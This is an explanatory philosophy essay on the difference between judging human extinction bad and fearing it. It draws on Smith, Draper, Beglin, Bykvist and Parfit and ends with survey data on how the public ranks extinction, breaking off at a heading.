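# Why human extinction can be judged bad without being frightening

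## What is the difference between judging an outcome bad and being frightened by it?

Human extinction is the death of all human beings, leaving no descendants. Some philosophers rank it among the worst things that could happen, while others hold that a world without people would harm nobody. People who hold the first view often seem to feel little fear of extinction. To judge whether this is true, and whether it is a mistake, we first need to distinguish the belief that extinction would be bad from the emotion of fear. The best-known argument for this distinction uses the example of an earthquake.

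In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith imagines how a humane European with no connection to China would react to news that an earthquake had swallowed the whole empire. The man would express strong sorrow, reflect on how precarious human life is, and perhaps work out how the disaster would affect European commerce. Then he would return to his business or pleasure and sleep soundly that night, though he would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day.

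Smith then asks whether such a man would let a hundred million people die to save his finger. He answers that nobody would, and that the world has never produced a villain capable of entertaining the idea. So although the man's "passive feelings" are stronger about his finger than about China, his "active principles" would lead him to give up the finger to save China. Smith attributes this to conscience, because he thinks benevolence is far too weak to overcome self-love. He pictures conscience as an impartial spectator inside the man, to whom the man is one of a multitude and no better than anyone else in it.

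Smith explains the correction by comparing it with eyesight. From his desk, a landscape of woods and distant mountains looks smaller than the room he sits in. He can compare their sizes properly only by imagining himself equally far from both, and habit has made this so easy that he hardly notices doing it. People compare their own interests with a stranger's in the same way, by taking the position of a third person. But Smith thinks this correction changes how people act much more readily than how they feel. Even the most ordinary upbringing teaches people to act with some impartiality on important occasions. He considers evening out the feelings themselves the hardest lesson in morality, and he suspects that the philosophers who tried to teach it went too far.

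This is a thought experiment, and Smith's only evidence is that readers recognize the man's reactions. It also proves a little less than people tend to think. The man does feel something, since Smith says he first expresses his sorrow strongly. His refusal alone also doesn't show that he judges the deaths to be worse than the injury. Smith holds that a poor man must not steal from a rich one even when the thief would gain more than the victim would lose, and a rule like that would forbid the trade whatever the numbers were. Smith's comparison with the landscape is what supports the claim that the man judges the deaths to be worse.

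The earthquake also differs from extinction in that it is over and happened to other people. The man feels no lasting grief about it, whereas fear of losing his finger keeps him awake. Extinction lies in the future, and if it came soon it would kill him too. Smith does not blame the man for sleeping soundly after the earthquake. "To what purpose should we trouble ourselves about the world in the moon?" he asks, and he adds that nature did well to make us care little about people whom we can neither serve nor hurt. That defence applies to an earthquake that is already over, but it applies to extinction only if nobody can do anything about it.

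### The belief, the emotion and the figure of speech

An evaluative judgement is a belief about how good or bad something is. Like other beliefs, it can persist without any feeling. For example, a doctor can believe that a disease is dreadful while calmly filling in a form about it.

Fear is a feeling of alarm at a danger, with bodily arousal and an urge to escape or protect. In *Frightening Times*, the philosophers Davide Bordini and Giuliano Torrengo (2020) give the example of Jack, who has broken the law and knows that the police are on their way. His heart pounds, he sweats and his mouth is dry. His fear has a definite object, the coming arrest, which he appraises as dangerous, and it pushes him to do something, such as run. Judging an outcome bad also has an object, but it need not come with a pounding heart or an urge to act. It also applies more widely, because a thing can be bad without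 being a danger to anyone. Whether fear is a fitting response to everything bad is therefore a separate question.

Ordinary English uses "afraid" for both. In *A Causal Theory of Experiential Fear*, Wayne Davis (1988) describes a woman, Kathy, who is afraid that it will rain. This description can be true even if she feels no fear, as long as she thinks rain is possible and would rather it didn't rain. From here on, "fearing that" will mean thinking an unwelcome thing possible and wishing it would not happen, with or without felt alarm. An everyday example of the emotion would be Kathy's fright at hearing footsteps behind her on an empty street.

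Davis defines the emotion of fear in terms of the attitude. A person experiences fear when they are actually thinking that some harm may come, and that thought directly causes involuntary arousal and unhappiness. The more of the arousal that comes from the thought, the more fear the person experiences. If Kathy's pulse doesn't change, she has the attitude but not the emotion. So a philosopher can sincerely say "I am afraid that humanity will not survive this century" with a resting heart rate. A survey answer about being "worried" could likewise report either the attitude or the emotion.

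Fearing that something will happen can still move a person to act. Davis takes from Robert Gordon, another philosopher of emotion, a distinction between acting out of fear and acting from a motive of fear. A driver thinks he might crash at his present speed and calmly brakes. He brakes because he is afraid that he might crash, but he is not acting out of fear, and nobody would think he had overlooked anything. The example matters for extinction because it shows that calm prevention is at least possible.

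"Afraid" can also describe a disposition. Bordini and Torrengo point out that we can truly call someone afraid of snakes while she is asleep, meaning that she is disposed to feel fear when she encounters or thinks of a snake. Somebody might be afraid of nuclear war in this sense and go for months without feeling anxious, so those months wouldn't show that the person has no fear of it.

### Feeling now and expecting to feel later

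Psychologists often class fear as an anticipatory emotion, which a person feels now when thinking about a future event. An expected emotion is one the person predicts they will feel when the event happens. For example, a patient whose stomach tightens at the sound of the drill in a dentist's waiting room has an anticipatory emotion. When they booked the appointment a month earlier and calmly thought "I'll hate that", they had only an expected one. That prediction may be accurate and may lead them to ask for a stronger anaesthetic, but it is a belief about a future feeling.

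This distinction is hard to apply to extinction. A person can predict feeling terror in the last weeks of a pandemic that kills everyone, but not how they will feel afterwards, because no one will be left to feel anything. People can still be sad about extinction, but only before it happens.

### Can the judgement really stand alone?

Some philosophers would object to sharply separating the belief that an outcome is bad from the fear of it, because fear is itself a way of evaluating. Patricia Greenspan (2019), in *The Evaluative Content of Emotion*, argues that fear represents its object as dangerous, and that the felt discomfort itself evaluates the object, rather than merely accompanying an assessment the person has already made.

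The dispute most relevant to extinction is about whether the judgment or the fear comes first. According to the reactive theory of emotion, a person must first recognize, without emotion, that something is dangerous, and then responds to that danger with fear. If so, a person incapable of fear could know about dangers just as well as everyone else. Rodrigo Díaz and Christine Tappolet reject the theory in *Reasons for Fear*. They think that a person may see a tiger about to attack without any prior thought about danger, and that fear may be how the person first recognizes the danger.

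Díaz and Tappolet's evidence is partly linguistic. In a corpus of more than a billion words of American English, they found 175 uses of "afraid because", 3 of which were followed by a mention of danger, threat, risk or harm. They also asked 51 people whether certain plain facts give reasons for fear, for example that an animal has big sharp teeth and is rapidly approaching. People agreed in 87 of 102 ratings, but when asked to explain, they used a word like "dangerous" in only 25 of those 87 cases. In the rest, they mostly used words like "attack", "sick" or "fall". A defender of the reactive theory will say that "attack" already implies danger. Díaz and Tappolet reply that no linguistic evidence could then count against the theory. That is fair, but it does not show that the people in the study had no thought of danger, because the way people justify a fear in words is weak evidence of whether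 the thought or the fear came first.

Díaz and Tappolet accept that a person can believe something is dangerous without feeling any emotion, and that fear sometimes follows from such a belief. Both sides therefore allow that someone can judge extinction to be terrible without being frightened. The two sides disagree here only about whether that person might be missing something they would have learned by being afraid.

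### What exactly would be bad, or frightening

We need to define extinction as carefully as we distinguish judgement from fear. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, starts from the biologist's definition, that a species is extinct when its last member dies. In one of her cases that strain this definition, a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can never rebuild the population. The species still exists, but she doubts that anyone who worries about extinction would take comfort from that. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that if humans slowly evolved into another species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone but nothing terrible need have happened, which is the reason for adding "with no descendants" to the definition. Greaves also observes that humanity must end at some point, if only with the heat death of the universe,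 so the catastrophe would be ending early.

An existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, covering any event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces the idea to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition covered both the annihilation of intelligent life from Earth and a permanent, drastic cut in its potential. Greaves lists examples in which people survive. A nuclear war or a pandemic might permanently reduce a much smaller humanity to subsistence, or an oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. These futures have victims, so a person frightened by an everlasting dictatorship can picture somebody living under it, perhaps their own grandchildren. Fear of an existential catastrophe is therefore not always fear of extinction.

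In Truthdig's *The Bright Side of Extinction* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres separates going extinct, the process by which the last people die, from being extinct, the state afterwards in which nobody exists. The distinction is modelled on individual death. The promise of a painless death would reassure someone who fears dying because it might hurt, but not someone who fears no longer existing. Torres writes that nearly everyone agrees that going extinct in a nuclear war would be very bad, whereas philosophers disagree sharply about being extinct. Humanity would also end up extinct, without any mass killing, if everybody freely chose to have no children.

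It matters a great deal whether a person has in mind the process of going extinct or the state of being extinct. Greaves compares existential catastrophes with the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004, which we call a catastrophe partly because of the deaths in the event itself. With early extinction, she says, most of the lost value lies in the time humanity would otherwise have had. If she is right, people who call extinction uniquely bad are thinking mainly of being extinct. Yet the flames, the hunger and one's own death are all part of going extinct. A person might be terrified of a nuclear war, judge the empty centuries after it to be far worse than the war, and feel nothing about those centuries. If asked whether they were frightened of human extinction, that person would say yes, which would be misleading because they fear only the war.

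### Three gaps

The complaint that people are not frightened enough of extinction can mean at least three things, and writers often slide from one to another.

To say that extinction can be judged bad without being frightening can mean that people judge it terrible but feel no emotion about it. To show this, a researcher would have to establish that someone really holds the judgement, then ask what they feel while thinking about extinction, or measure their arousal. Calm on an ordinary day would not be enough, because people can fear something without feeling afraid at that moment, as a sleeping woman may still be afraid of snakes. The researcher would also have to specify which emotion is missing, since Smith's man, who is sad and then sleeps, feels sorrow but not alarm.

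It can mean that people do feel something, but that the feeling does not match the size of the loss, as in Smith's story. Detecting such a mismatch requires comparing feelings about losses of different sizes, such as a finger and a hundred million lives, or a hundred deaths and a million. It also requires an account of what a matching feeling would be, since presumably nobody thinks that a loss a million times greater should make the heart beat a million times faster.

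It can also mean that people do not act on what they judge or feel. The evidence for this has to be conduct, such as how people vote, what they give up and which work they choose, considered alongside whether they could have done anything useful. Smith's man has no such gap when it comes to causing harm, since he would rather lose his finger than cause the deaths. But his horror at that trade does not show whether he would go to any trouble to prevent an earthquake he had no part in causing.

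Fear of an outcome and action to prevent it can occur separately. An epidemiologist who spends her career preventing pandemics and sleeps well every night may lack the fear, but she plainly acts on the judgement that a pandemic would be bad. We can't tell from how well she sleeps whether she takes the danger seriously. Her neighbour lies awake over nuclear war but has never even written a letter about it, and his insomnia has not made war any less likely.

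## Is fear a fitting response to everything bad?

Lying awake in fear of nuclear war does nothing to prevent it, but the fear may still be the right response to the danger. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object deserves it, even if the emotion is useless or harms the person who has it. Many also use "merited", "appropriate" or "warranted" to mean the same thing. In *Affective Engagement*, Pál-Wallin (2025) lists fear as fitting for what is dangerous or threatening, anger for what is offensive, and sadness for loss. Fear of a cocker spaniel puppy is unfitting because the puppy threatens nobody.

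Whether an emotion is fitting is a separate question from whether it does any good. In *Disappointment, Sadness, and Death*, Kai Draper (1999) imagines being cornered by a dangerous beast of a kind that is more likely to attack if it senses fear. He ought to stay calm if he can, yet the beast still merits fear. An emotion can also be fitting even when it is morally wrong to feel it. Pál-Wallin describes a traveller whose partner promised to meet them at the airport, but forgot and went out drinking. The traveller's anger is fitting, but it may be morally wrong, because the partner is so sensitive about letting people down that the anger would cause them a month of excruciating pain.

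In a 2000 paper, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson named the mistake of confusing these assessments the "moralistic fallacy". As Yao summarizes it, a philosopher commits this fallacy by inferring, directly from the claim that an emotion is morally inappropriate, that it represents its object inaccurately. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' discussion of *Rational Sentimentalism* gives the example of a racist joke, which could be funny, and so merit amusement, even though there are moral reasons not to be amused.

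It is a mistake to infer that a fear is unfitting because it is useless, just as it is a mistake to infer this because the fear is immoral. Adam Smith defends sleeping soundly after the earthquake on the grounds that losing sleep would do no good. Even if he is right, a man who lay awake grieving would not have misjudged the earthquake.

People can also make the opposite mistake of inferring that something is frightening from the benefits of fearing it. Pál-Wallin borrows a case in which an evil demon threatens to kill you unless you admire him. You have an excellent reason to admire the demon, but the threat does not make him admirable. Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind. A campaigner who believes that frightened people would do more to prevent extinction has the same kind of reason to fear it, which doesn't show that extinction is frightening.

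It is less clear whether someone who lacks a fitting emotion is making a mistake. Draper says that when he calls a response merited, he does not mean that anyone ought to have it. Selim Berker, as Pál-Wallin reports his view, thinks the facts that make an emotion fitting count in its favour but do not establish that it is required or even permitted. On Berker's view, someone who stays calm about a thing that merits fear may simply not have had one reasonable response, like a person who sits through a good comedy without laughing. Roderick Chisholm, by contrast, understood fittingness as a kind of requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*. On his view, the calm person falls short in some way. So even if extinction were proved to merit fear, it would take a further argument to show that calm people are making a mistake.

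### Does one's own death merit fear?

Philosophers have argued about the fear of death since antiquity, and most of what they say can be adapted to the death of everybody. Epicurus held that pleasure is the only thing good for its own sake and, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Death Bad?* (2020) explains, that fear of death ruins people's lives by making them anxious. He argued that death is not bad for the person who dies, because only what people experience can be good or bad for them, and the dead experience nothing. It is therefore foolish, he thought, to fear something that won't be bad when it comes. His Roman follower Lucretius added that we don't mind having missed the ages before we were born, so we should not mind missing the ages after we die.

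The usual reply is that death is bad because of what it takes away. Thomas Nagel's essay "Death" is the best-known modern discussion of this deprivation account. Travis Timmerman's *Why Lament a Bad Death?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, illustrates it with a boy of ten and a man of ninety who both die of Ebola. The boy's death seems much worse for him, and the deprivation account explains why, since he loses decades of good life and the man loses a few years at most. The account also allows that death can be good for someone who otherwise faced only agony.

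Fred Feldman, another defender of the account, turned it into a formula, which Draper quotes. In simplified form it is:

value of an event for a person = value of their life if it happens − value of their life if it does not

Feldman imagines dying in a plane crash on the way to Europe. If his life would be worth 500 with the crash and 1,100 without it, the crash has a value of 500 − 1,100 = −600 for him, so he concludes it would be a terrible misfortune.

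Draper accepts the subtraction but thinks the conclusion doesn't follow from it. He points out that he failed to find Aladdin's lamp today. A life with three wishes from an all-powerful genie would have been vastly better than the one he will lead, so by Feldman's formula his failure was a disaster. Yet it would be absurd for him to be upset about it. The formula measures comparative badness, meaning how much worse something is than the alternative, whereas pain is bad in itself, whatever would have happened otherwise.

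Draper later makes the same point with an example of something plainly good. He imagines enjoying a wonderful massage from Bjorn when he would otherwise be enjoying an even better one from Bjorn's partner, Sven. Suppose that Bjorn's massage is worth 8 and Sven's would have been worth 10. Getting Bjorn's massage is then comparatively bad, with a value of −2, but every minute of it is pleasant, so fear would not be a fitting response.

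Draper went on to claim that nothing merely comparatively bad ever merits fear. David Beglin sets out the argument, which comes from a 2012 chapter, in *Fearing Death as Fearing the Loss of One's Life*. It concerns only a person's fear for themselves, and fear of being dead rather than of dying. Draper thinks that neither death nor its consequences can be bad in itself for the one who dies, so he concludes that one's own death does not merit this kind of fear.

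He uses two cases to support the link between fear and what is bad in itself. A big snarling dog merits fear because its bite would hurt, but it would be odd to fear the dog only because the medical bills would leave you unable to afford a fine wine. Losing money and having to cancel a long-awaited holiday in Barcelona may merit disappointment, but fear would be unfitting.

Beglin replies with a counterexample. He imagines Loiselle, who is near the end of the early stages of Alzheimer's disease and in her lucid moments dreads what will become of her. Few people would call her fear irrational. Some of what she fears, such as confusion and distress, is bad in itself. But Beglin argues that she may also fear losing her sense of who she is and her agency, which he defines as the abilities that let her deliberate and act on what she cares about. He cites the testimony of real patients, including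 Dr. M, a professor and poet who said that she no longer felt herself as she lost her command of language. Losing one's agency and sense of self appears to be merely comparatively bad, yet it seems to merit fear. Beglin thinks that death merits fear too, because it takes away a person's agency completely.

An obvious objection is that patients fear the experience of losing themselves, which the dead don't have. Beglin answers that the experience is painful partly because people already care about what they are losing. That seems right, but it's hard to separate that experience from the loss itself in an actual patient, and Loiselle's fear may be fitting only because she will be there to notice. Draper's examples, a bottle of wine and a holiday, are small things to lose, so they cannot show that fear would be out of place when somebody stands to lose nearly everything.

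A better test would take away almost everything good without adding any suffering, and Draper has described two such cases. In the 2012 chapter, a powerful being keeps him alive forever but anaesthetizes him so that he is conscious for only one second a day, too briefly to enjoy anything or to know where he is. Draper finds this bleak because it contains nothing of value, but he does not think it merits fear. In 1999, however, he imagined a person who learns that a brain injury tomorrow will leave her unable to suffer or to enjoy anything, and he wrote that she would be "horrified and rightly so". The two futures are very similar, so Draper can hold both views only if horror is not a kind of fear. But if the woman could escape the injury by running, she would surely run with her heart pounding, which is fear by Draper's own definition. It is difficult to see how that fear would be mistaken.

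Some philosophers argue that fearing death is rational because death is bad, while Epicureans argue that fearing it is irrational because death is harmless. Adam Patterson argues that neither conclusion follows on plausible accounts of what makes an emotion rational. Everyday cases suggest why. Someone facing a robber with a realistic toy gun is in no danger, but their fear is reasonable given what they can see. A woman whose husband died last year has suffered something very bad, but sadness fits it better than fear because his death is no longer a danger.

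Even a convinced Epicurean might be terrified of dying. Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists against a person's own judgement, and the standard example is fear of flying in somebody who believes that flying is safe. Hine (2017), in *Recalcitrant Fears of Death*, discusses the problem such fears pose for the theory that fear of death consists partly of a belief about death. Judging extinction bad without fearing it is the reverse case. The theory allows for this, because a person can hold the belief without having the other parts of fear.

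### The same argument about extinction

Draper wrote about a person's fear for themselves, but we can construct a parallel argument about the state in which nobody exists:

1. Something merits fear only if it, or something it leads to, would be bad in itself for somebody.
2. When humanity is extinct there is nobody left for anything to be bad for, and no human suffering.
3. So being extinct does not merit fear, however great the loss.

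If this argument works, someone can consistently believe that extinction would be an immense loss and not fear it. We can apply Feldman's subtraction to the whole of history by subtracting the value of a history in which humanity lasts for millions of years from the value of one in which it ends this century. The result may be an enormous negative number. But the number in the Aladdin's lamp case was also enormous, and fear was not a fitting response there, so the size of the loss would not make fear of extinction fitting either.

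How bad extinction is also depends on which future we compare it with. It is comparatively terrible if humanity would otherwise flourish, but it might be comparatively good if the alternative were an everlasting tyranny in which nearly everyone was miserable, just as death can be good for a person who has only agony ahead.

Almost by definition, no people would suffer once humanity was extinct. Many animals still would, but many suffer now, and it isn't obvious that our absence would make things worse for them. Someone could also hold that a world without humans is bad in itself, even though it is bad for nobody. Many people would find this hard to accept, because the world had no humans for billions of years before we evolved and few of us consider that a tragedy. Lucretius made a similar argument about the time before a person's birth.

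A more serious limitation is that humanity can't be extinct without first going extinct. If that happened through a war or a pandemic, the suffering would be bad in itself, and Draper's principle gives no reason to be calm about it. Even if humanity ended because everybody freely chose to have no children, the last people would grow old with no one younger to look after them. They might also find that much of what they did had lost its point, a possibility the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has explored. So the argument applies only to the long absence of people after extinction, not to anything living people would go through beforehand.

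The claim that only something bad in itself merits fear is more doubtful. The case of the woman facing the brain injury suggests that it is false, at least when a person stands to lose nearly everything that matters to her. So one's own death in a catastrophe is probably something to fear, even if it is painless. But her case gives little reason to fear the long absence of people afterwards. She already exists and cares about the life the injury would take from her, whereas the people who would have been born in the year 3000 will never exist if we go extinct, so none of them stands to lose a life they already care about.

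Draper's argument also leaves out fear for other people. A mother can be afraid for her son without being in any danger herself, and if a pandemic threatens to kill everyone, her fear for him is as fitting as any fear. She might even fear for unborn grandchildren, if she expects them to be born and then die in it. Fear for people who will never be born is stranger, because it's hard to say what we would be afraid would happen to them.

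But people also fear for things that cannot suffer. A crowd watching a cathedral burn may be afraid that the roof will fall in, and some of them will have racing hearts and an urge to do something, though none of them thinks the building will feel it. If their fear is fitting, a threat to something precious can merit fear even when its loss would not in itself be bad for anyone. Humanity's future might be precious in the same way. A defender of Draper could answer that the crowd is feeling sadness in advance, or fear for the firefighters. That may be true of some of them, but for the rest it seems to redescribe their fear just to save the principle.

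So the argument succeeds only in part. It gives no reason to be calm about going extinct. It is strongest when applied to the empty centuries afterwards, and whether those merit fear depends on cases such as the cathedral, about which reasonable people disagree.

### Which emotions might fit instead?

If fear does not fit the centuries without people that would follow extinction, some other emotion might. In his 1999 paper, Draper tries to determine which losses merit distress, given that a loss can be worse than the alternative without meriting it.

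He begins with disappointment. Jury duty prevents him from going to Barcelona with his dearest friends, and this is far less of a loss, by Feldman's formula, than failing to find Aladdin's lamp. But disappointment fits the cancelled trip and not the missing lamp, because he was very likely to go and it was reasonable to hope for it. Draper proposes that severe disappointment is fitting, other things being equal, when three conditions hold:

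- A person is highly likely to receive a large benefit.
- Knowing this, they hope for it.
- Some event stops them from getting it, and so from having a much better life.

The condition about likelihood helps explain why an early end to humanity would differ from an end billions of years from now. If physics makes it impossible for life to continue forever, then missing eternity is like being unable to leap over tall buildings, and Draper doubts that anybody should be upset about a lack of that sort. Nagel had objected that if we were all bound to die after six months of agony, the prospect would be no less unpleasant for being inevitable. Draper answers that agony involves distress by its nature, whereas merely going without something does not. An avoidable extinction this century that cut off a future we had good reason to expect looks much more like the cancelled trip.

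Applying this to extinction raises two difficulties. First, Draper has in mind benefits that the disappointed person would have received, and nobody alive today would have lived to see the year 3000 anyway. We would have to say that disappointment can also be fitting when others miss out, as a grandfather's might be when his granddaughter loses a scholarship. Second, someone who thinks extinction is likely no longer meets the condition about likelihood. Draper acknowledges a similar problem with a plague-ridden world where dying young is normal. He replies that his conditions are sufficient for disappointment but not necessary, so when they fail, disappointment might still be fitting on other grounds.

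Timmerman, in The Philosophers' Magazine, starts from the opposite case, a death that hardly deprives its victim of anything. Two assassins independently shoot Trevor, and the first bullet kills him one second before the second would have. His death deprives him of only one second of life, so on the deprivation account it is hardly bad for him, and Timmerman accepts this. He argues that if we could either stop Trevor's first assassin or save Amanda, another victim who would then live for many years, we should obviously save Amanda. Yet it is surely appropriate for Trevor to lament his death.

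In an equivalent case for extinction, a virus kills everyone on a Monday, but an unstoppable asteroid would have killed them all on Tuesday anyway. The virus deprives humanity of only one day, yet it would be bizarre to tell people dying on Monday that they had almost nothing to lament. If both examples are right, a huge comparative loss need not merit distress (Aladdin's lamp) and a tiny one can merit a great deal of it (Trevor), so we cannot work out what to feel about extinction by calculating how much value it would destroy.

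Timmerman tentatively proposes that lament should depend on both how much good life a person could justifiably expect and how much was possible for them. He includes possibility because of cases like a teenager who knows he will die of muscular dystrophy in his twenties. The teenager doesn't expect to live longer, but it is appropriate for him to lament what he won't have. The same would be true of people who had become convinced that humanity had only fifty years left.

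Sadness depends less on what people expected. Draper thinks it is a fitting response to losing something we are emotionally attached to, even if the loss is unavoidable. He has enjoyed visiting New York but, as a Californian, would not much mind never going back. Woody Allen, he says, would be deeply depressed at leaving for good, because New York is his city. On this view, someone attached to humanity, or to a language or musical tradition she hoped would outlive her, has a reason to be sad that someone without such attachments lacks. Pál-Wallin goes further and argues that whether any emotion is fitting depends on everything the particular person cares about. If he is right, there may be no single answer to how people ought to feel about extinction.

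An Epicurean would object that forming such attachments is unwise, since nothing lasts. Draper replies that attachments give most people's lives much of their meaning, so living without them could well be worse than the sadness it avoids. He admits that this reply is little more than a suggestion.

Grief is closely related to sadness but usually follows a loss. Grief for humanity would have to come beforehand, as it sometimes does for the family of someone who is dying. For most people today, that would mean grieving over something that may never happen. Grief therefore seems fitting only when extinction is close or nearly certain, and sadness at the possibility fits better before then.

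Dread is the hardest of these emotions to separate from fear. Draper imagines learning that he will soon see a dear friend for the last time. He says he would dread this even if a spell would make him forget her, and even if someone new would immediately take her place in his affections. He would never notice the loss, and his life would be no less pleasant. This is closer to extinction than most of his other examples, because nobody will be left to miss humanity. If a loss that nobody will notice can merit dread, the empty centuries after extinction might merit it too. Whether that dread counts as fear is partly a question about words. Dread is at least a kind of fearful expectation, although it may involve less of an urge to run.

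### Does being bad just mean meriting a bad feeling?

Some philosophers hold the fitting-attitude theory of value, which defines the good as what merits a favourable attitude and the bad as what merits an unfavourable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the theory to Franz Brentano, who wrote that the good is what is worthy of love, and to A. C. Ewing. If the theory is true, it is contradictory to say that extinction would be terrible but merits no negative attitude.

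The theory does not imply that extinction merits fear. The unfavourable attitudes Ewing describes include dislike, disapproval and avoidance, and a person can have any of these while calm. Fear is merited only by fearsome things, which are one kind of bad thing. So somebody who calmly prefers that humanity survive, and would go to some trouble to ensure it, may already have a fitting attitude.

The theory becomes more demanding when it has to explain how bad something is. It seems natural to say that one thing is worse than another when it merits a stronger unfavourable response. Extinction would then merit a far stronger response than any ordinary disaster, and mild regret would be much too weak. The main objection to this way of ranking things comes from Krister Bykvist's *No Good Fit* (2009), and Orsi sets it out in *Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods* to answer it.

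Bykvist argues that the strength of a fitting feeling depends partly on our distance from its object, while the object's value does not. This distance can be personal, a matter of time, or a matter of whether the event is real. It is fitting to be more pleased by your own child's pleasure than by another child's equal pleasure, even though your child's pleasure isn't better. A recent tragedy involving a few people can merit more distress than the Punic Wars, which were presumably worse. And 100 people who died yesterday merit more distress than 101 who might have died but did not.

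This objection is a problem for the theory, but it helps explain why people can be calm about extinction. An extinction ten thousand years from now would be distant from us in all of these ways, since it is far off in time, would kill nobody we know and may never happen. If Bykvist is right about his examples, a weak feeling about it could be fitting, even though it would be worse than any disaster in history.

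Orsi defends the theory by defining value in terms of what it would be fitting to feel at "zero distance". He borrows the veil of ignorance from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used it to ask what principles people would choose if they set aside their own place in society. On this version, a thing is good to the degree that it would be fitting to favour it from behind the veil. Someone behind the veil does not know which child is their own or which century is the present, so the two children's pleasures merit the same response, and the Punic Wars merit more distress than the smaller recent tragedy.

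Bykvist had already considered this answer and thought it failed for worlds with nobody in them to respond. One of his examples is a world containing unhappy egrets but no past, present or future being who could contemplate them. Anyone thinking about this world knows it isn't the actual one, because they exist. They therefore can't get behind the veil, and so can never be at zero distance. In standard logic, any claim about what would follow from an impossible condition is automatically true, so the definition would count the unhappy egrets as good, which is absurd. Orsi replies that being behind the veil only requires us to give certain facts no weight, not to forget them, so we can know that the egrets are imaginary and still set that aside.

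Human extinction is a less difficult case than the egrets. Nobody would be left to respond after extinction, but the world would have a past that included us. We can believe without contradiction that our own world will one day have no people in it, and we can respond to that prospect now, from an earlier time in the same world.

Hurtig (2019) argues that defenders of the theory need to explain how something's value in the actual world could depend on a favourable attitude that exists only in another possible world. Orsi himself later came to doubt the theory. In *The explanatory objection to the fitting attitude analysis of value*, he and Garcia suggest that having value appears to be a different property from being a fitting target of attitudes. Even without the theory, badness would still be linked to attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all sides agree that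 it is fitting to disapprove of what is bad, and they disagree only about whether the badness explains why disapproval is fitting or the other way round.

Orsi's reply also allows for calm. He accepts that once we lift the veil, our actual distance from an event can count again and outweigh what would be fitting at zero distance. So a person could rank extinction as the worst of all disasters from behind the veil and still have good reason to feel little about a remote extinction in ordinary life. The strength of that reason depends on when the extinction is expected. Someone who expects it within ten years cannot say that it is far off or that it will happen only to strangers. They and their children may face a painful death, and Draper himself allows that pain merits fear.

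## How bad do people judge human extinction to be?

Before asking whether people fear extinction too little, we need to know how bad they think it would be, and why. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), believed that most people underestimate its badness. He compares three outcomes:

- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of people
- a nuclear war that kills everyone

Losing 99% of people would be worse than peace, and losing everyone would be worse still. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater. He predicted that most people would choose the first, between peace and losing 99%, but he thought the second was "very much greater".

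His reason is that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, whereas civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If we compare that whole possible history to a day, everything so far has taken a fraction of a second. If a war killed 99% of people, the survivors might rebuild and still have nearly all of that history ahead of them, but it would be lost if everyone died.

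Parfit thought two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would mourn all the happiness future people would have had. The second group thinks the sum of happiness matters little, but cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, whose highest achievements probably lie in future centuries. Parfit expected the most progress in ethics, because very few people had studied it without religious assumptions before about 1960. Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, finds this focus on ethics too narrow. He adds that human beings can care morally for one another more than for anything else, so a world with people in it would be richer even if art and science never advanced again.

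Counting only deaths gives the opposite answer to Parfit's. In a world of 8 billion people, a war that kills 99% would kill 7.92 billion more people than peace, while extinction would kill only 80 million more than that war. His question therefore helps separate people who judge extinction by the number of deaths from people who judge it by the future it would prevent.

### Testing Parfit's prediction

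Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested the prediction on about 2,500 lay people in Britain and the United States. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. On scales from 1 to 7, these participants averaged 6.0 for how strongly they felt extinction needs to be prevented and 5.7 for whether they had a moral obligation to prevent it. The better they expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be (a correlation of 0.51).

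For the main studies, the researchers changed Parfit's outcomes slightly. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations, and they left the kind of catastrophe unspecified. They also lowered the deaths in the middle outcome from 99% to 80%, to make it more plausible that humanity would recover.

Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe as best and everyone dying as worst then answered the main question, "In terms of badness, which difference is greater"? They counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80% dead and everyone dead over the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead.

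They randomly gave 1,251 British participants one of five versions:

- **Basic:** the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people.
- **Zebras:** it kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras, whose loss would probably affect humans little.
- **Sterilization:** it leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children, but kills nobody.
- **Reminder:** a note after the basic version asks participants to consider the long-term consequences. It points out that humanity could recover from losing 80% and go on to a long future, but has no future if everyone dies.
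- **Utopia:** unless everyone dies, humanity goes on to a very long future without war, crime or sadness, after recovering from any catastrophe.

They then repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and the basic and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. They recruited the 71 through social media groups about existential risk and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The table shows the share of those answering the main question who found extinction uniquely bad.

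| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, since fewer than a quarter of the British and American public found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version. But many people answered differently when the description changed slightly. In a summary also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert describes lay views on the question as relatively unstable. He suspects this is partly because the question is hard and partly because most people have hardly thought about it.

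### Do people think only of the victims?

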